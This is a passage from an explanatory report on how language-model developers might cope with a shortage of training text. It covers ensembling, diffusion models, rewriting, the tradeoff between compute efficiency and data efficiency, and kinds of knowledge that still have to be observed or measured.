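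These savings take a lot of compute. A compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens uses a 10-million-parameter model and about 1e16 FLOP. Training five 1.4-billion-parameter models on the same tokens, with 16 passes each, uses about 1e20 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much. At the same ratio, training on the 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable web text would take about 3e31 FLOP, more than 100 times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Frontier developers can use only weaker versions of the method.

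Another proposal was to replace standard language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion models, which hide a random selection of tokens and predict them from the words on both sides. Each pass over a text hides different tokens, so the model has something new to predict. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens. For diffusion models, repeated data was almost as good as fresh data for up to about 100 passes, compared with four for standard models. With 100 million tokens, the best standard model had made 50 passes over the data and the best diffusion model had made 500.

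Later work found that most of this advantage came from comparing diffusion models with weak standard models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that standard models can match it with suitable safeguards against memorisation. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models. Under the usual settings, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the standard one 3.88. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, the diffusion model's loss fell to 3.48 and the standard model's to 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so the small remaining gap doesn't show that diffusion is worse. Hiding some tokens from a standard model still helped, by about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

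The table converts these gains into time, using the delay formula and 2.4-fold annual growth in training sets.

| Method | Real text used (tokens) | Equivalent increase in data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding some tokens (Xu and colleagues) | 200 to 400 million | 1.3 times | 0.3 years |
| Rewriting (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 200 million | 1.48 times | 0.4 years |
| Rewriting with added explanations (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 200 million | 1.8 times | 0.7 years |
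| Faithful rewriting (Yu and Xiong) | 0.4 to 4 billion | 3.4 to 5.2 times | 1.4 to 1.9 years |
| Five combined models (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 200 million | 3.75 times | 1.5 years |

The gains were measured from different starting points, so they can't simply be multiplied together, although the 2026 study found that rewriting and ensembling work better in combination. The datasets are also tiny. Even 4 billion tokens is only 1/25,000 of the usable web, and nobody has shown that the same multiples hold at the scale of the web.

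### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

A data-efficient method gets the same result from less data, and a compute-efficient method gets it from fewer calculations. Improving one can worsen the other. Ensembling, for example, saves data but uses far more compute. Diffusion models can need up to 16 times more compute than standard models when both train on fresh text in a single pass.

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually measure compute efficiency. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models and tests on a common scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a result that took 6e25 FLOP one year would take 1e25 the next.

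When the compute needed to train a model falls sixfold in a year, the data needed doesn't necessarily fall as much. If the smaller run kept the same ratio of tokens to parameters, its data would shrink by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. If the improvement came from using less compute per token, the data wouldn't shrink at all. A developer who the uses the saved compute to train a better model, keeping the total at 6e25 FLOP, needs as many tokens as before. Compute efficiency relieves a shortage of text only if developers keep their training runs small, which Kaplan considers possible even at the frontier.

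### What still has to be observed?

Recent events are the simplest case, since a model can't deduce who won yesterday's election, however long it reasons. It can look up the result with a search tool, which makes retraining less urgent, but somebody still has to count the votes and report them. Such reports contain too little text to fill a training set, but they are a reason to keep access to good news sources.

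Unrecorded skills are harder to collect. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before the instruments show it, and a mechanic may recognise a failing bearing by its sound. If nobody has written this knowledge down, a rewriting model has nothing to rewrite, and a simulator can't include it because its builders don't know it. Asking these workers to explain what they do captures part of their skill. To capture the rest, a developer has to record them at work, along with what happened afterwards.

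In the sciences, generated data can supplement measurements, but some measurements are needed to produce it. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. Its developers then used a version of the model to predict structures for about 350,000 more proteins and trained on the confident predictions as well, which made it more accurate. Laboratories still have to run experiments to get useful data on proteins unlike any they have studied, or on properties they have never measured, such as how a new drug behaves in the liver.
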